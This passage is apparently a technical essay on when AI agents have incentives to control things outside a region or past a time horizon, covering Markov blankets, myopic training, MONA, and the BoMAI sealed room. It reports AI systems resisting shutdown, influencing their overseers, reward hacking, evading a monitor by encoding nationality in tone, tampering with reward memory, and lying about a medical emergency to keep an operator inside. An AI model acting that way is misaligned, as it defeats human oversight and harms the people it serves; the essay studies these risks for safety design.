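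The blanket does limit how much about the grid can matter. All states of the grid that leave the socket live have the same effect on the crop. The reply to Shimi concludes more generally that a goal on one side of a blanket gives an agent reason to care only about a summary of what is on the other side. It adds that this resembles instrumental convergence, because all goals on the near side depend on the same summary. For example, a greenhouse, a bakery and a hospital use electricity very differently, but each needs a live socket.

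A Markov blanket also doesn't have to match a physical boundary. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues illustrate this with the knee-jerk reflex in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Neurons in the spine make the leg kick, and they respond both to commands from the patient's brain and to the tap of a doctor's hammer. Because the brain's command and the hammer both directly affect these neurons, the hammer belongs to the Markov blanket of the command, a state inside the patient's head. In the greenhouse, the agent's call and the weather both affect the grid, so the blanket around the agent's decision to call includes the grid and the weather, even though neither is near the walls.

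Conversely, a system can touch its surroundings only at a physical boundary that still doesn't screen them off. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, simulated two chaotic systems that influence each other only through one boundary variable each. Over ten million runs, the interior of one still carried information about the interior of the other after both boundary variables were fixed. This information almost vanished when they disconnected the systems. They then calculated the same quantity exactly for a model of six interacting magnetic spins, and found that the boundary screened off perfectly at equilibrium but less well the further the model was from it. These models are tiny, and some researchers suspect that boundaries screen off better in larger systems. But a greenhouse that constantly takes in power and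 gives off heat is also far from equilibrium.

Whether the inside and outside of a region are independent given its boundary can depend on whether one knows the boundary's whole history or only its present state. After a cold week, the soil in a poorly insulated greenhouse and the pond outside may both still be cold, even though the glass between them has warmed up. The glass's current temperature doesn't account for this correlation, but a complete record of its temperature would. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, argue that this is the general pattern. There is rarely reason to expect independence given only the present state of a system's sensors and actuators, but under mild assumptions it holds given their whole history. This independence doesn't prevent the outside from affecting the inside, since cold still passes through the glass.

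Closure doesn't imply independence either. If the sealed greenhouse and a field next door were planted with seeds from the same batch, a poor harvest in the field is evidence of a poor harvest inside. But neither harvest affects the other, so the agent gains nothing by improving the field.

### How a coarse diagram can hide a path

Suppose someone leaves the grid out of the greenhouse diagram, so that only call → crop remains. The diagram is incomplete but accurate, because the call does affect the crop. It passes both tests of closure because it contains no outside variables, even though the greenhouse has not changed.

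Leaving out moments in time has the same effect. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) studies processes that run faster than they are measured. If the data include only every second time step, each arrow in the resulting diagram stands for a path of two arrows in the real process. In the paper's example, one variable affects another only through a third, but the coarser diagram shows a direct arrow from the first to the second. Someone who trusted that diagram would conclude that controlling the outcome requires intervening on two variables, when one is enough.

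For the greenhouse, this means a diagram can include the grid and still omit the path through it. Suppose the diagram records the grid's state only once a day, at midnight. The agent calls in the morning, the operator prevents a failure at noon, and the grid would have recovered by midnight even without the call. The midnight readings don't depend on the call, so no path runs from the call through them, and the crop seems to respond to the call directly.

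Better statistics can't always recover what the diagram leaves out. Hyttinen and colleagues cite a proof that the fast process generally remains ambiguous even with unlimited data and a known sampling rate, because several different processes can produce the same coarse diagram. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (2023) explains that hidden intermediate variables make it impossible to tell a direct effect from an indirect one, so one can often learn only that one variable is an ancestor of another. That would show that the call affects the crop, but not whether the effect goes through the grid.

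If the coarse diagram correctly summarises the finer one, any failure of closure in the coarse diagram also occurs in the finer one. Each arrow in the coarse diagram stands for a directed path in the finer one, so a path through an outside variable remains when someone adds detail. However, the added detail may show that closure fails even where it held in the coarse diagram.

We can always add detail to a causal diagram. Bruineberg and colleagues call conditional independence "model-relative", and note that the hammer in their example strikes a tendon, not the spinal neurons, so a finer diagram would put more steps between the hammer and the neurons. Closure is also relative to a model, and nobody can establish it against every variable that a diagram might have included. The path criterion applies only to variables in the diagram, but a designer can name the outside things that matter,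 such as the grid, the technician, the laboratory and the rented computers, and include each one at every time when the agent might affect it and it might affect the crop.

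## Why a short horizon removes incentives over the later future

To show that an agent has no reason to control anything outside a region, a designer has to list the outside variables and check each one for a causal path to the utility. A time limit requires no such list. If the greenhouse agent's utility is the weight of the crop on day 30, the agent has no reason to control anything that happens from day 31 on, because later events can't change that weight. This includes events that nobody has thought of.

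### The argument

The argument has two premises:

- The utility function takes as arguments only variables whose values are final by some time T, the horizon.
- No cause comes later than its effects.

Suppose a directed path ran from some variable X, later than T, to the utility. The last variable before the utility is one of the utility's arguments, so its value is final by T. Each earlier variable on the path is a cause of the next, so its value must also be final by T. This would include X, but X is later than T, so the path can't exist.

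So no variable later than T is an ancestor of the utility. By the path criterion, the agent has no control incentive on any of them, and it would gain nothing even if it could set them at will. If we count everything after T as "outside", full closure holds. This remains true in a more detailed diagram, because the extra arrows also run forward in time. A more capable agent also has no more to gain from controlling these variables than a simple one.

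The agent therefore has no reason to prevent the replacement planned for day 40, but the technician already has that plan on day 20. If the plan leads the technician to neglect a machine that is about to be replaced, the agent has reason to change the technician's behavior this month.

Physics guarantees the second premise, but a designer can break the first by accident. The horizon is the time when the score becomes final, which may be long after the events it describes. Suppose the agent's utility is the crop's weight as recorded on the morning of day 31. The horizon is then day 31, and the agent has an incentive to influence what happens to the crop overnight. If an auditor can revise the record until day 90, the horizon is day 90.

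The argument doesn't cover side effects. An agent that gains nothing from day 31 has no reason to preserve anything for that day, so it might run the lamps hard enough to burn them out on the last night. Anything it acquires for use before day 30, such as a neighbour's generator, will also remain under its control afterwards.

### Discounting is not a cut-off

Many AI systems learn from rewards that lose value with delay. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. The proof requires rewards beyond the horizon to have a weight of exactly zero. With any larger weight, a big enough distant reward can still outweigh an immediate one. At 100 steps away, it has to be more than about 37,600 times as large with a factor of 0.9, but only about 2.7 times as large with a factor of 0.99.

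If rewards are capped at one unit per step and the discount factor is 0.9, all rewards from step 100 onwards are worth at most 0.00027 units in total, so the agent will never give up more than that to increase them. But an agent choosing between two otherwise equal actions will still pick the one that gives it more influence later.

*MONA*, the paper on short-sighted training with an overseer's approval, describes a sharper alternative in which each action counts only the rewards within a fixed number of steps. This window moves forward with the agent. With a 30-day window, the greenhouse agent on day 1 cares about the crop up to day 30, but on day 20 it will care about the crop up to day 49. It might then hold back seed that the day 1 agent would rather count as harvest. Rewards beyond the first window therefore affect how the agent will act inside it, and the agent on day 1 may have reason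 to restrict its own later choices. According to *MONA*, this effect is likely to be hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimising for the whole future. A fixed end date or a single-step window avoids the problem.

### Everything before the horizon stays exposed

A shutdown on day 20 comes before the horizon, so the agent still has a reason to prevent it. Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that this reason follows from the goal itself, not from any general tendency towards self-preservation.

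Clark treats possible human intervention as a discount on the goal, equal to the chance of an intervention times the expected loss from it. Suppose the technician has a 5% chance of shutting the greenhouse agent down on day 20, which would leave 60 kg of crop instead of 100 kg. The discount is then 2 kg. The agent would give up as much as 2 kg of crop to remove the risk for certain, or as much as 1 kg for a measure that works half the time.

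A shorter horizon reduces this discount without removing it. If a shutdown is equally likely on every day of the month, an agent with a one-day goal faces about a thirtieth of the month's risk, and many ways of resisting would lose the agent more than they could recover. Similarly, theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Clark cites, imply that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button.

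One exception is an agent that sets timers on day 1 to run the lamps and the water for the whole month, since being shut down on day 20 would not hurt its results. Clark also limits the argument to agents that see no benefit in correction. An agent that expects the technician to catch a leaking valve it would have missed may do better under supervision. Other agents need some further safeguard before T, and one proposal combines the horizon with a sealed room.

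### How training can reach past the horizon

So far the agent has been a planner with a known utility function. But machine learning systems are produced by training, which can favour effects that they should ignore in each individual decision.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can change the data they will see later. They call the incentive to do this "hidden" if the change would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it wouldn't. They built two very simple tests to see which training methods make learners act on the incentive.

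In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes that prediction less accurate, but it also makes the other number exactly zero in the next round, and so easy to predict.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always brings half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it costs a full point in the next. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current round counted and the learner should always defect. (Here defection is the *desired* result, because it shows that the learner ignores later rounds.)

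Learners trained with ordinary methods passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Learners in large populations often failed. Each learner's objective was still as short-sighted as before, but learners that had invested in later rounds tended to score well at selection time, so the process copied them.

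Failures occurred even when selection followed every round, which leaves no time for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was picking up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too and is already collecting the benefit. Q-learning, a method that estimates each action's value from past rewards, failed in a similar way without selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it seldom changed its move, most of its experience of cooperating came right after it had cooperated, so it estimated cooperation to be about as good as defection.

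A simulation of news recommendation showed the result in a more concrete setting. Showing users an article raised their interest in similar ones and affected whether they came back. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions of what users would click, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster.

None of this contradicts the proof, which concerns an agent's decision and its utility. The process that selects agents has a separate horizon. For example, a company might run a hundred greenhouse agents, score each on its 30-day harvest and copy the best ones every month. An agent that leaves good soil behind or has taught its technician not to interfere will do better next month. The company would be selecting for both behaviors, even if no agent had a goal beyond day 30.

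Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that another learner inherits the benefit of each investment. The company could likewise move every agent to a new greenhouse each month. Rotation brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the ordinary level in the two simple tests, although small populations with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

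### When the system has learned a different goal

A training process that takes no account of anything past the horizon might still produce a system that cares about the later future. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons, like the CoinRun agent that learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists several kinds of motive that would do equally well in training. Some systems would want influence after release, or something that leads almost directly to it. Others, called schemers, would want whatever that influence makes possible, and others would have a mix of more distant motives that happens to produce the same behaviour. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes one version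 of the risk as a model that pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later.

Training on short episodes, meaning bounded runs after which the reward no longer changes, doesn't favour one of these motives over another if they lead to the same behaviour. The choice of task probably matters too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term results makes it more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode, whether the episodes are short or long. For example, training a model on a day's work towards a ten-year plan might teach it to care about the plan.

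*Open Problems with Myopia* also distinguishes short-sighted training from short-sighted thinking, and adds that short-sighted thinking may not be enough either. In its example, pressing a button gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about this episode should press it. But suppose the agent reasons that its predecessor was the same kind of agent and so made the same choice. If it presses, its predecessor pressed too, and its total for this episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its total is 0. So it refrains, as an agent with long-term goals would.

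The proof still holds here because nothing in the next episode affects the agent's utility, and the agent isn't trying to influence that episode. But a designer relying on the proof would expect the agent never to give up present reward for later reward, and this agent behaves as if it were making that trade. One response is to build agents that consider only what their decisions cause, not what those decisions are evidence for. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that such an agent might rewrite itself to accept these implicit bargains, since agents that accept them do better in many situations.

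A further problem is that a horizon shapes behaviour reliably only if the agent knows what time it is. Suppose pressing the button gives 1 point now but takes 10 points from every agent acting after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000 should not press it.

### Can a short-sighted objective do useful work?

The horizon argument would be correct but nearly useless if short-sighted objectives could specify only trivial tasks. One of the clearest exchanges on whether they can specify more followed *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, a post by the researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2021).

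Hubinger proposes an optimiser whose objective concerns only its own next action, not the action's consequences. For example, its goal could be to give the answer closest to that of a trusted process called HCH, an imagined hierarchy in which a person answers questions with the help of many copies of themselves. The optimiser might reason about the distant future to work out what HCH would answer, and its own answer might have large effects on that future, but its objective would not depend on those effects. Hubinger therefore thinks it would have no incentive to deceive anyone.

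Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and a prominent pessimist, replied that the work itself requires foresight. An AI that designs a nanosystem, a molecular-scale machine, has to choose the design for what it will do over hours and days. This is true even if the parts that do the choosing are short-sighted, just as it is true even though transistors have no foresight. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, framed the objection in terms of problems instead of agents, arguing that some problems inherently require long horizons. If a short-sighted system appears to solve one by imitating HCH, then HCH is supplying the foresight, and HCH may be dangerous or, more likely, not capable enough.

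A commenter called dxu, trying to reconstruct Yudkowsky's view, asked whether *any* sufficiently powerful objective might be non-myopic. On this view, a model that imitates a far-sighted process either leaves out the part that makes the process useful, or reproduces that part in full and is no safer than the original. Deception and good planning come from the same kind of reasoning, so no simple filter will remove one and keep the other.

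Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceptive process yields deception, so he recommended imitating a process that isn't deceptive. Imitating HCH is preferable to running it because HCH would be far too slow. He also conceded that HCH is probably not capable enough and suggested stronger objectives that he believed a short-sighted optimiser could still pursue safely.

A short horizon suits some tasks better than others. A month of greenhouse work is useful, and someone can weigh the result on day 30. But if the task is to breed wheat that will resist disease for twenty years, any score that becomes final on day 30 has to include a forecast. Whoever makes the forecast then has to do the long-term thinking, and the agent has a reason to influence the forecast, even though it has none to influence the wheat in later years.

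### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

*MONA* leaves foresight to an overseer, who gives each action an approval score based on an estimate of how much it will help later on. The overseer scores the action without seeing what it leads to, so later events can't affect the score.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first two, which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, they gave both methods the same rewards. The only difference was whether rewards from the second step counted towards the first.

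In the first environment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate evaluation rewarded the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

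The second environment was a loan office. The model first rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, while a monitor watched, and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet the monitor almost never caught it. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant favourably and an English one with the same finances more doubtfully. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers switched the nationalities. The MONA model showed no such drop and scored about as well as the permitted information allowed.

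The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the reference data for neural network agents:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
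| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

*MONA* also tested progressively longer horizons in a simpler version of the same grid. Longer horizons made the cheating strategy more common. But when the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, so an agent with a poor overseer can fail if its horizon is very short.

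The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In one version of the loan task, a second model with frozen weights finished each case, and the first model's actions were approved according to the score of the second model's decision. The cheating returned because the first model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through its tone. In the terms of the proof, the approval now came after the second model's decision and depended on it, which moved the horizon later.

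The agent could also still take a single harmful step. It has a control incentive on the approval itself, so it may have reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. Designers therefore have to keep each step too small to do serious harm. An agent trained this way also can't learn strategies whose value nobody can foresee, so Hubinger's critics were partly right. *MONA* gives the example of the 37th move in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would be very unlikely to have approved it in advance.

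Exact approval is available only in toy settings, so in Camera Dropbox Heath replaced it with approval from trained classifiers. These estimate how likely an action is to belong to the intended behaviour or to the cheating one. The best run showed no cheating, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat. The result also comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiments.

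## Why a boundary in space gives no such guarantee

The horizon argument rules out every variable later than T at once, including those nobody has thought of. A designer might hope to get the same result for a region by replacing "later" with "outside". The premises would then be:

- The utility function takes only inside variables as arguments.
- No outside variable causes an inside variable.

The proof would then work as before. Any path traced back from the utility would reach only inside variables, so no path to the utility could start outside.

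This argument is valid, but its second premise is usually false. The original version relied on the premise that no cause comes later than its effects, which is always true, so the events before T include all their own causes since the agent started. The events in a greenhouse usually do not. For example, the wall socket inside affects the crop, but the power grid outside affects the socket through a cable.

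Physics doesn't provide a similar guarantee for a boundary in space. In *A general framework for cyclic and fine-tuned causal models*, Vilasini and Colbeck (2021) define causal diagrams without reference to space or time, then ask where and when the variables could be. In ordinary cases, the only requirement is that each effect lies in its cause's future, meaning that a signal travelling no faster than light could get from the cause to the effect. This rules out influence on the past but allows influence in both directions across a wall. The argument from time would fail only if there were something like a closed timelike curve, a path through space-time that returns to its own past. Such curves occur in exotic solutions of general relativity.

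### The loop out of the greenhouse and back

A simple drawing of the greenhouse and its surroundings would have two boxes with an arrow in each direction, because the greenhouse and the grid affect each other. Causal diagrams can't contain loops, but this one disappears once the diagram shows time. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a tutorial on inferring causes from time series, calls the two-box drawing a summary graph, which shows what causes what but not when. The full graph, with a separate node for every variable at every moment, has no loops. Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs*, explain that two variables can cause each other only if at least one of them covers several moments. In their example, aspirin relieves a headache and a headache is a reason to take aspirin, but each dose and each headache affects only what comes after it.

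Suppose that any influence takes a day to cross the greenhouse wall. Unrolled over time, the loop becomes a path:

call on day 11 → grid power on day 12 → crop on day 13 → crop on day 30 → utility

The path leaves the region and comes back, and every arrow between two days runs forward in time. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that because causes can't act backwards, the ban on cycles restricts only links between variables at the same moment. The order of time doesn't rule out this path, so the agent can have a control incentive on the power on day 12.

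In the same diagram, a decision on day 1 can affect the outside from day 2 onwards, and the outside can affect the final crop up to and including day 29. The agent can therefore have a control incentive on outside events on any of those 28 days. The horizon rules out day 30 and everything after it, but limiting the goal to one greenhouse doesn't rule out any other days.

The technician who can cut the power is on such a path. If the agent's report on day 18 affects the technician's decision on day 19, and that decision affects the crop from day 20, the agent can have a reason to influence the technician.

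### Blocking half of the loop

The loop has to cross the boundary twice, so a designer can break it by blocking either crossing. This follows from the proof by Everitt and colleagues, which requires only that one half of the path be missing.

If the outward crossing is blocked, the greenhouse can still receive sunlight and weather forecasts, but it can't affect anything beyond its walls. If the inward crossing is blocked, people can watch the crop through a window but can't affect it. The agent's lamps might then keep the neighbours awake, but only as a side effect.

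Blocking some crossings in each direction may not be enough. Suppose the agent can affect the street lights and the technician can affect the crop. If flickering lights bring the technician to inspect the greenhouse, these two links form a path from the agent to the crop through the outside world. The designer therefore also has to know how things outside the greenhouse affect one another.

*The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes his proposal to keep all outside input from reaching AI systems created in a simulated world. People would watch the simulation, but the AI systems must not be able to tell how people react, since they could otherwise manipulate people into letting them out.

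Control closure requires more than this. If the observers stop the simulation when they dislike what they see, their reaction changes what an AI system achieves, even if the system never perceives it. The system's behaviour then affects its utility through the observers' opinion. A system that worked out that it had observers could have a reason to behave in ways they would like.

The same difficulty arises whenever a person supervises an agent. To correct the greenhouse agent, the technician has to find out what it is doing, which requires an outward crossing, and then change something, which requires an inward one. So if the correction affects the crop, informed correction before the horizon is a loop across the boundary. Blocking either crossing would leave the agent no reason to interfere with the technician, but the technician could no longer supervise it effectively. Without the outward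 crossing, the technician could still switch the agent off, but only for reasons unrelated to anything it did, such as a coin toss. Without the inward crossing, the technician could observe the agent but not change anything.

### How well engineers can isolate a system

Engineers can block many influences from crossing a boundary in space, but never all of them. Cuffaro and Hartmann (2021), in *The Open Systems View*, describe a closed system as one that exchanges no energy, matter, heat, information or anything else with its environment. They find reasons in physics to think that the universe is the only closed system. Nothing can shield a system from gravity, for example. They cite a thought experiment by the mathematician Émile Borel in which someone moves a few grams of matter at about the distance of the star Sirius. Within seconds of reaching Earth, the resulting change in gravity would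 completely alter the microscopic state of a gas in a container.

The weight of a crop is much less sensitive to distant influences than the path of a molecule. Elga (2005), in *Isolation and folk physics*, explains the difference with a rock on a desk. Distant objects exert forces on the rock that are either tiny or nearly constant, and tiny changes in force are very unlikely to affect what the rock visibly does, so we can treat it as isolated for most purposes. Cuffaro and Hartmann also accept treating a system as closed when outside influences are negligible for the purpose at hand.

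Even a very sensitive system can be isolated in a practical sense. Elga imagines a machine that beeps or whistles depending on the last movement of a speck of dust in a sealed container. Moving a one-pound moon rock by a foot would soon change the whole sequence of sounds. But nobody could work out which movement of the rock leads to which sound, so the best anyone can do is treat the machine as a fair coin. An agent that wanted beeps would gain nothing by moving the rock, because its chance of a beep would be one half either way.

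This kind of isolation depends on what the agent can measure and calculate. Roulette wheels in the 1970s looked random to most people, but Elga points out that the initial speeds of the wheel and ball gave significant information about where the ball would land. A more capable agent might therefore find a use for a causal path that people can safely ignore.

Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, argues that no living or engineered system can be closed, because organisms must take in energy and materials and get rid of waste, and machines must exchange energy with their surroundings to do work. Such systems can have only "effective spatial closure", meaning that their exchanges with the environment are steady enough for them to behave predictably. This closure lasts only while other conditions stay the same. Ellis's example of its failure is COVID-19, which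 spread from one place to the whole world and stopped thousands of flights.

Predictability is not the same as control closure, however. The greenhouse might have a perfectly steady power supply *because* the agent keeps calling the grid operator. Control closure is closer to another idea Ellis describes, the heat bath, which is an environment so large that the system has a negligible influence on it. The outdoor air is roughly a heat bath for a greenhouse, but the grid operator is not, because the agent's calls can influence what the operator does.

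A designer could come close to closure for a single month by supplying the greenhouse with everything in advance. Lamps that draw one kilowatt for 16 hours a day use 480 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, about as much as seven electric-car batteries hold. The greenhouse would still warm the air outside slightly, but that would have almost no effect on the crop.

### Closure and usefulness

The sealed greenhouse can be useful because its product can wait. If the crop leaves on day 31, the agent's utility is already final, and nothing people do with the crop can change it. (A proposed design for a sealed room, whose door ends the episode when it opens, relies on the same order of events.)

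Anything that leaves earlier can reopen the loop if people can react to it. Suppose the owner receives a growth report on day 10 and might respond by sending more fertiliser or cancelling the project. The agent then has a reason to write whatever report leads to the largest crop, which may not be the most accurate one. Outputs other than messages can have the same effect. If the technician can see the lamps on at night and takes this as a sign that all is well, the agent may have a reason to keep them on when the plants need darkness.

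Many useful systems have to affect the world before their utility is final. A system that manages traffic is useful only if it affects drivers while it runs, and their reactions change the traffic it has to manage next. One could instead score it on a fixed traffic simulation, but then it would get no credit for real improvements that the simulation didn't predict.

A translation program is an easier case, because a checker inside the machine could score each translation and fix the utility before the customer reads it. If the score is instead the customer's rating, the customer is an outside variable on the path from the translation to the utility, and the program can have a reason to make a doubtful passage sound confident. The internal checker removes that reason, but it also prevents the customer from lowering the score for a mistake the checker missed.

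### How far the loop can reach

Distance does provide one real guarantee, because no influence travels faster than light. Suppose an influence leaves the greenhouse, reaches an outside event at distance r, and returns within a time T. It has to cover a distance of at least 2r, and it can cover at most cT, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. So

r ≤ cT/2

If T is the time left until the horizon, the agent can't have a control incentive on anything farther away than this. As in the horizon argument, the designer doesn't need a list of outside variables. The trouble is how quickly the distance grows:

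| Time until the horizon | Maximum distance | Within that distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | The building next door |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | Neighbouring towns |
| 1 second | 150,000 km | The whole Earth |
| 30 days | 390 billion km | Every planet in the solar system |

With a horizon of one millisecond, the agent has no reason to control a power station 300 km away, because a round trip would take at least two milliseconds. But Elga notes that light can cross the Earth's diameter in a twentieth of a second. A round trip takes about a tenth of a second, so with any longer horizon, the speed of light no longer puts any place on Earth out of the agent's reach.

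Full closure is harder still, because an outside event needs only a one-way trip to affect the crop, so the relevant distance doubles to cT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* explains that, in relativistic theories, deriving an event from an earlier state of the world requires the complete state of every place from which a signal could have reached it. For a plant in the middle of a greenhouse ten metres across, those places all lie within the walls only if the earlier state is no more than about 17 nanoseconds before the event. Physicists call the set of events fully determined by a region's present state its domain of dependence, and this domain shrinks inwards from the walls at the speed of light.

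Most real influences are much slower than light. A phone call takes minutes and a delivery takes days, so a greenhouse agent with an hour left may have few useful ways to affect the outside. But these delays depend on the available technology and on what the agent has prepared. If it arranged on day 1 for a generator to start when it receives a radio signal, it could use that generator within a fraction of a second on day 30.

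For most tasks, then, a designer can establish closure only by examining the particular region. The designer has to find what the agent can affect outside, follow those effects through the people and equipment there, and check that none of them gets back into the region before the horizon. Whether the region is closed can also change while the agent is running. A greenhouse closed on day 1 may no longer be closed on day 8 if someone installs a telephone.

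## The sealed room whose door ends the episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a region where one rule about a door replaces most of the search for causal paths through the outside world. Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), learns by reinforcement inside a sealed room. They call it "unambitious" because it should have no reason to seek power beyond the walls. They extended the work in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), and it remains the most fully worked example of closure.

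### The room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent chooses its actions only to maximise the total reward for the current episode. The computer has no connection to the outside world, and no information can leave the room while the door is closed.

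The operator can press a button to leave at any time. Before the door opens, the computer completes the episode by recording a reward of 0 and an empty reply for every remaining step. If the operator has given a reward of 0.9 at each of the first 60 steps and then leaves, the episode's total reward is 54, and nothing that happens afterwards can change it. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

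The operator is there to judge work that no program can score, such as a research proposal. An automatic scorer could replace the operator for simpler tasks, and Cohen and colleagues stress that having a person in the room is not a safety measure.

### How the door turns a wall into a deadline

The causal graph for this design contains the agent's actions, the operator's replies and rewards, the state of the room and the state of the outside world. During an episode, actions affect the room, and the room affects the replies and rewards. The room and the outside world affect each other only between episodes, when the operator can leave and return.

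Suppose the agent persuades the operator, during episode 5, to do something outside. The effect can travel like this:

action in episode 5 → operator → outside world → room in episode 6 → reward in episode 6

This path leaves the room and comes back, like the path from the greenhouse agent's call through the grid to the crop, but it comes back only after the door opens, when the rewards for episode 5 are already final. The agent choosing actions in episode 5 gives no weight to the rewards for episode 6. No path runs from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on anything outside.

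The door turns a spatial boundary into a temporal one, because the agent can't affect anything outside until after the door opens, which happens only after the horizon. The horizon argument therefore applies to all the agent's effects on the outside. The designer needs to know that nothing gets out early, but doesn't need to know how things outside affect one another.

This depends on the zeros. If the operator could leave after step 60, try out the agent's advice and come back to award the other 40 rewards, events outside the room could again affect the agent's utility.

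But the zeros also give the agent a reason to keep the operator in the room. Wei Dai gave an example in the comments on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). If the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, the agent will answer no even if they do, because a yes would make the operator leave. Cohen accepted a partial remedy, in which the operator gives a single reward that ends the episode.

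The operator is inside the room, so the design does not remove any incentive the agent has to influence the operator. If the greenhouse technician were sealed in with the crop for the month, the agent would have no reason to influence anyone outside, but it could still have a reason to influence the technician, the person best placed to correct it.

### How the agent learns and plans

BoMAI learns what its environment is like by weighing a vast collection of world-models. Each model gives probabilities for the next reply and reward, based on everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. Each starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the models that predict well. At the start of each episode, the agent takes the single most probable model and follows the policy that would earn the most reward in that episode if the model were true.

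An agent that always did this might never find out what other actions can achieve. In some episodes, therefore, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions. The probability of such an episode is

p = min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant and the information gain measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to change if it watches the mentor. Cohen explained on the forum why the agent doesn't explore by itself. The agents he had considered that seek information efficiently are insatiably curious, and would try killing everyone just to check whether it earned a high reward.

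The agent needs the mentor less and less. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. An episode goes to the mentor with probability p and, when it does, yields information roughly in proportion to p, so the expected gain per episode is at least proportional to p². These gains must add up to a finite total, so p has to shrink faster than 1/√i, where i is the episode number. At that rate the squares would be 1/i, and their sum would be infinite.

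The agent also comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, assuming that the hypotheses it considers include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Its predictions then become accurate for both its own actions and the mentor's. The agent chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward under its model, so that prediction is at least as high as the one for the mentor's policy. The errors in both predictions vanish over time, so any shortfall from the mentor's actual reward does too. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than any human, since people rarely learn everything they could from their observations, but they prove only that it reaches the mentor's level.

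### When the agent's model differs from the graph

The graph describes the real room, but the agent plans with its own model of it. A false model can give the agent a reason to interfere where the true graph gives none, as with an agent that wrongly believes the street lights warm its plants. Cohen and colleagues found a case in which experience might not correct the agent's model.

The agent's world-model could treat the reward as the number the operator enters or as the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit everything the agent has seen, but they can lead to different actions. An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that eventually sets the cell to its maximum. Under that model, events after the door opens can still change the reward for the episode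 that has just ended.

Here the designer has set the horizon correctly, but the agent has learned a later one. In the greenhouse example, the true horizon moved because an auditor could revise the crop record.

A commenter on the forum worried that the agent might try to cause more runs of itself that ended with a high reward. Cohen replied that one could construct a world-model reflecting this reasoning, in which the reward is whatever a randomly chosen copy of the agent receives. He added that the plan has the same form as tampering with the memory cell, because the operator would have to leave the room to carry it out.

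Cohen and colleagues conclude that one can't directly infer from an influence diagram's "nice" properties that an agent in that situation will behave "nicely". The path criterion shows what the agent would gain in reality, but to predict what it will do, one also has to know which model it will plan with.

### A penalty for memory

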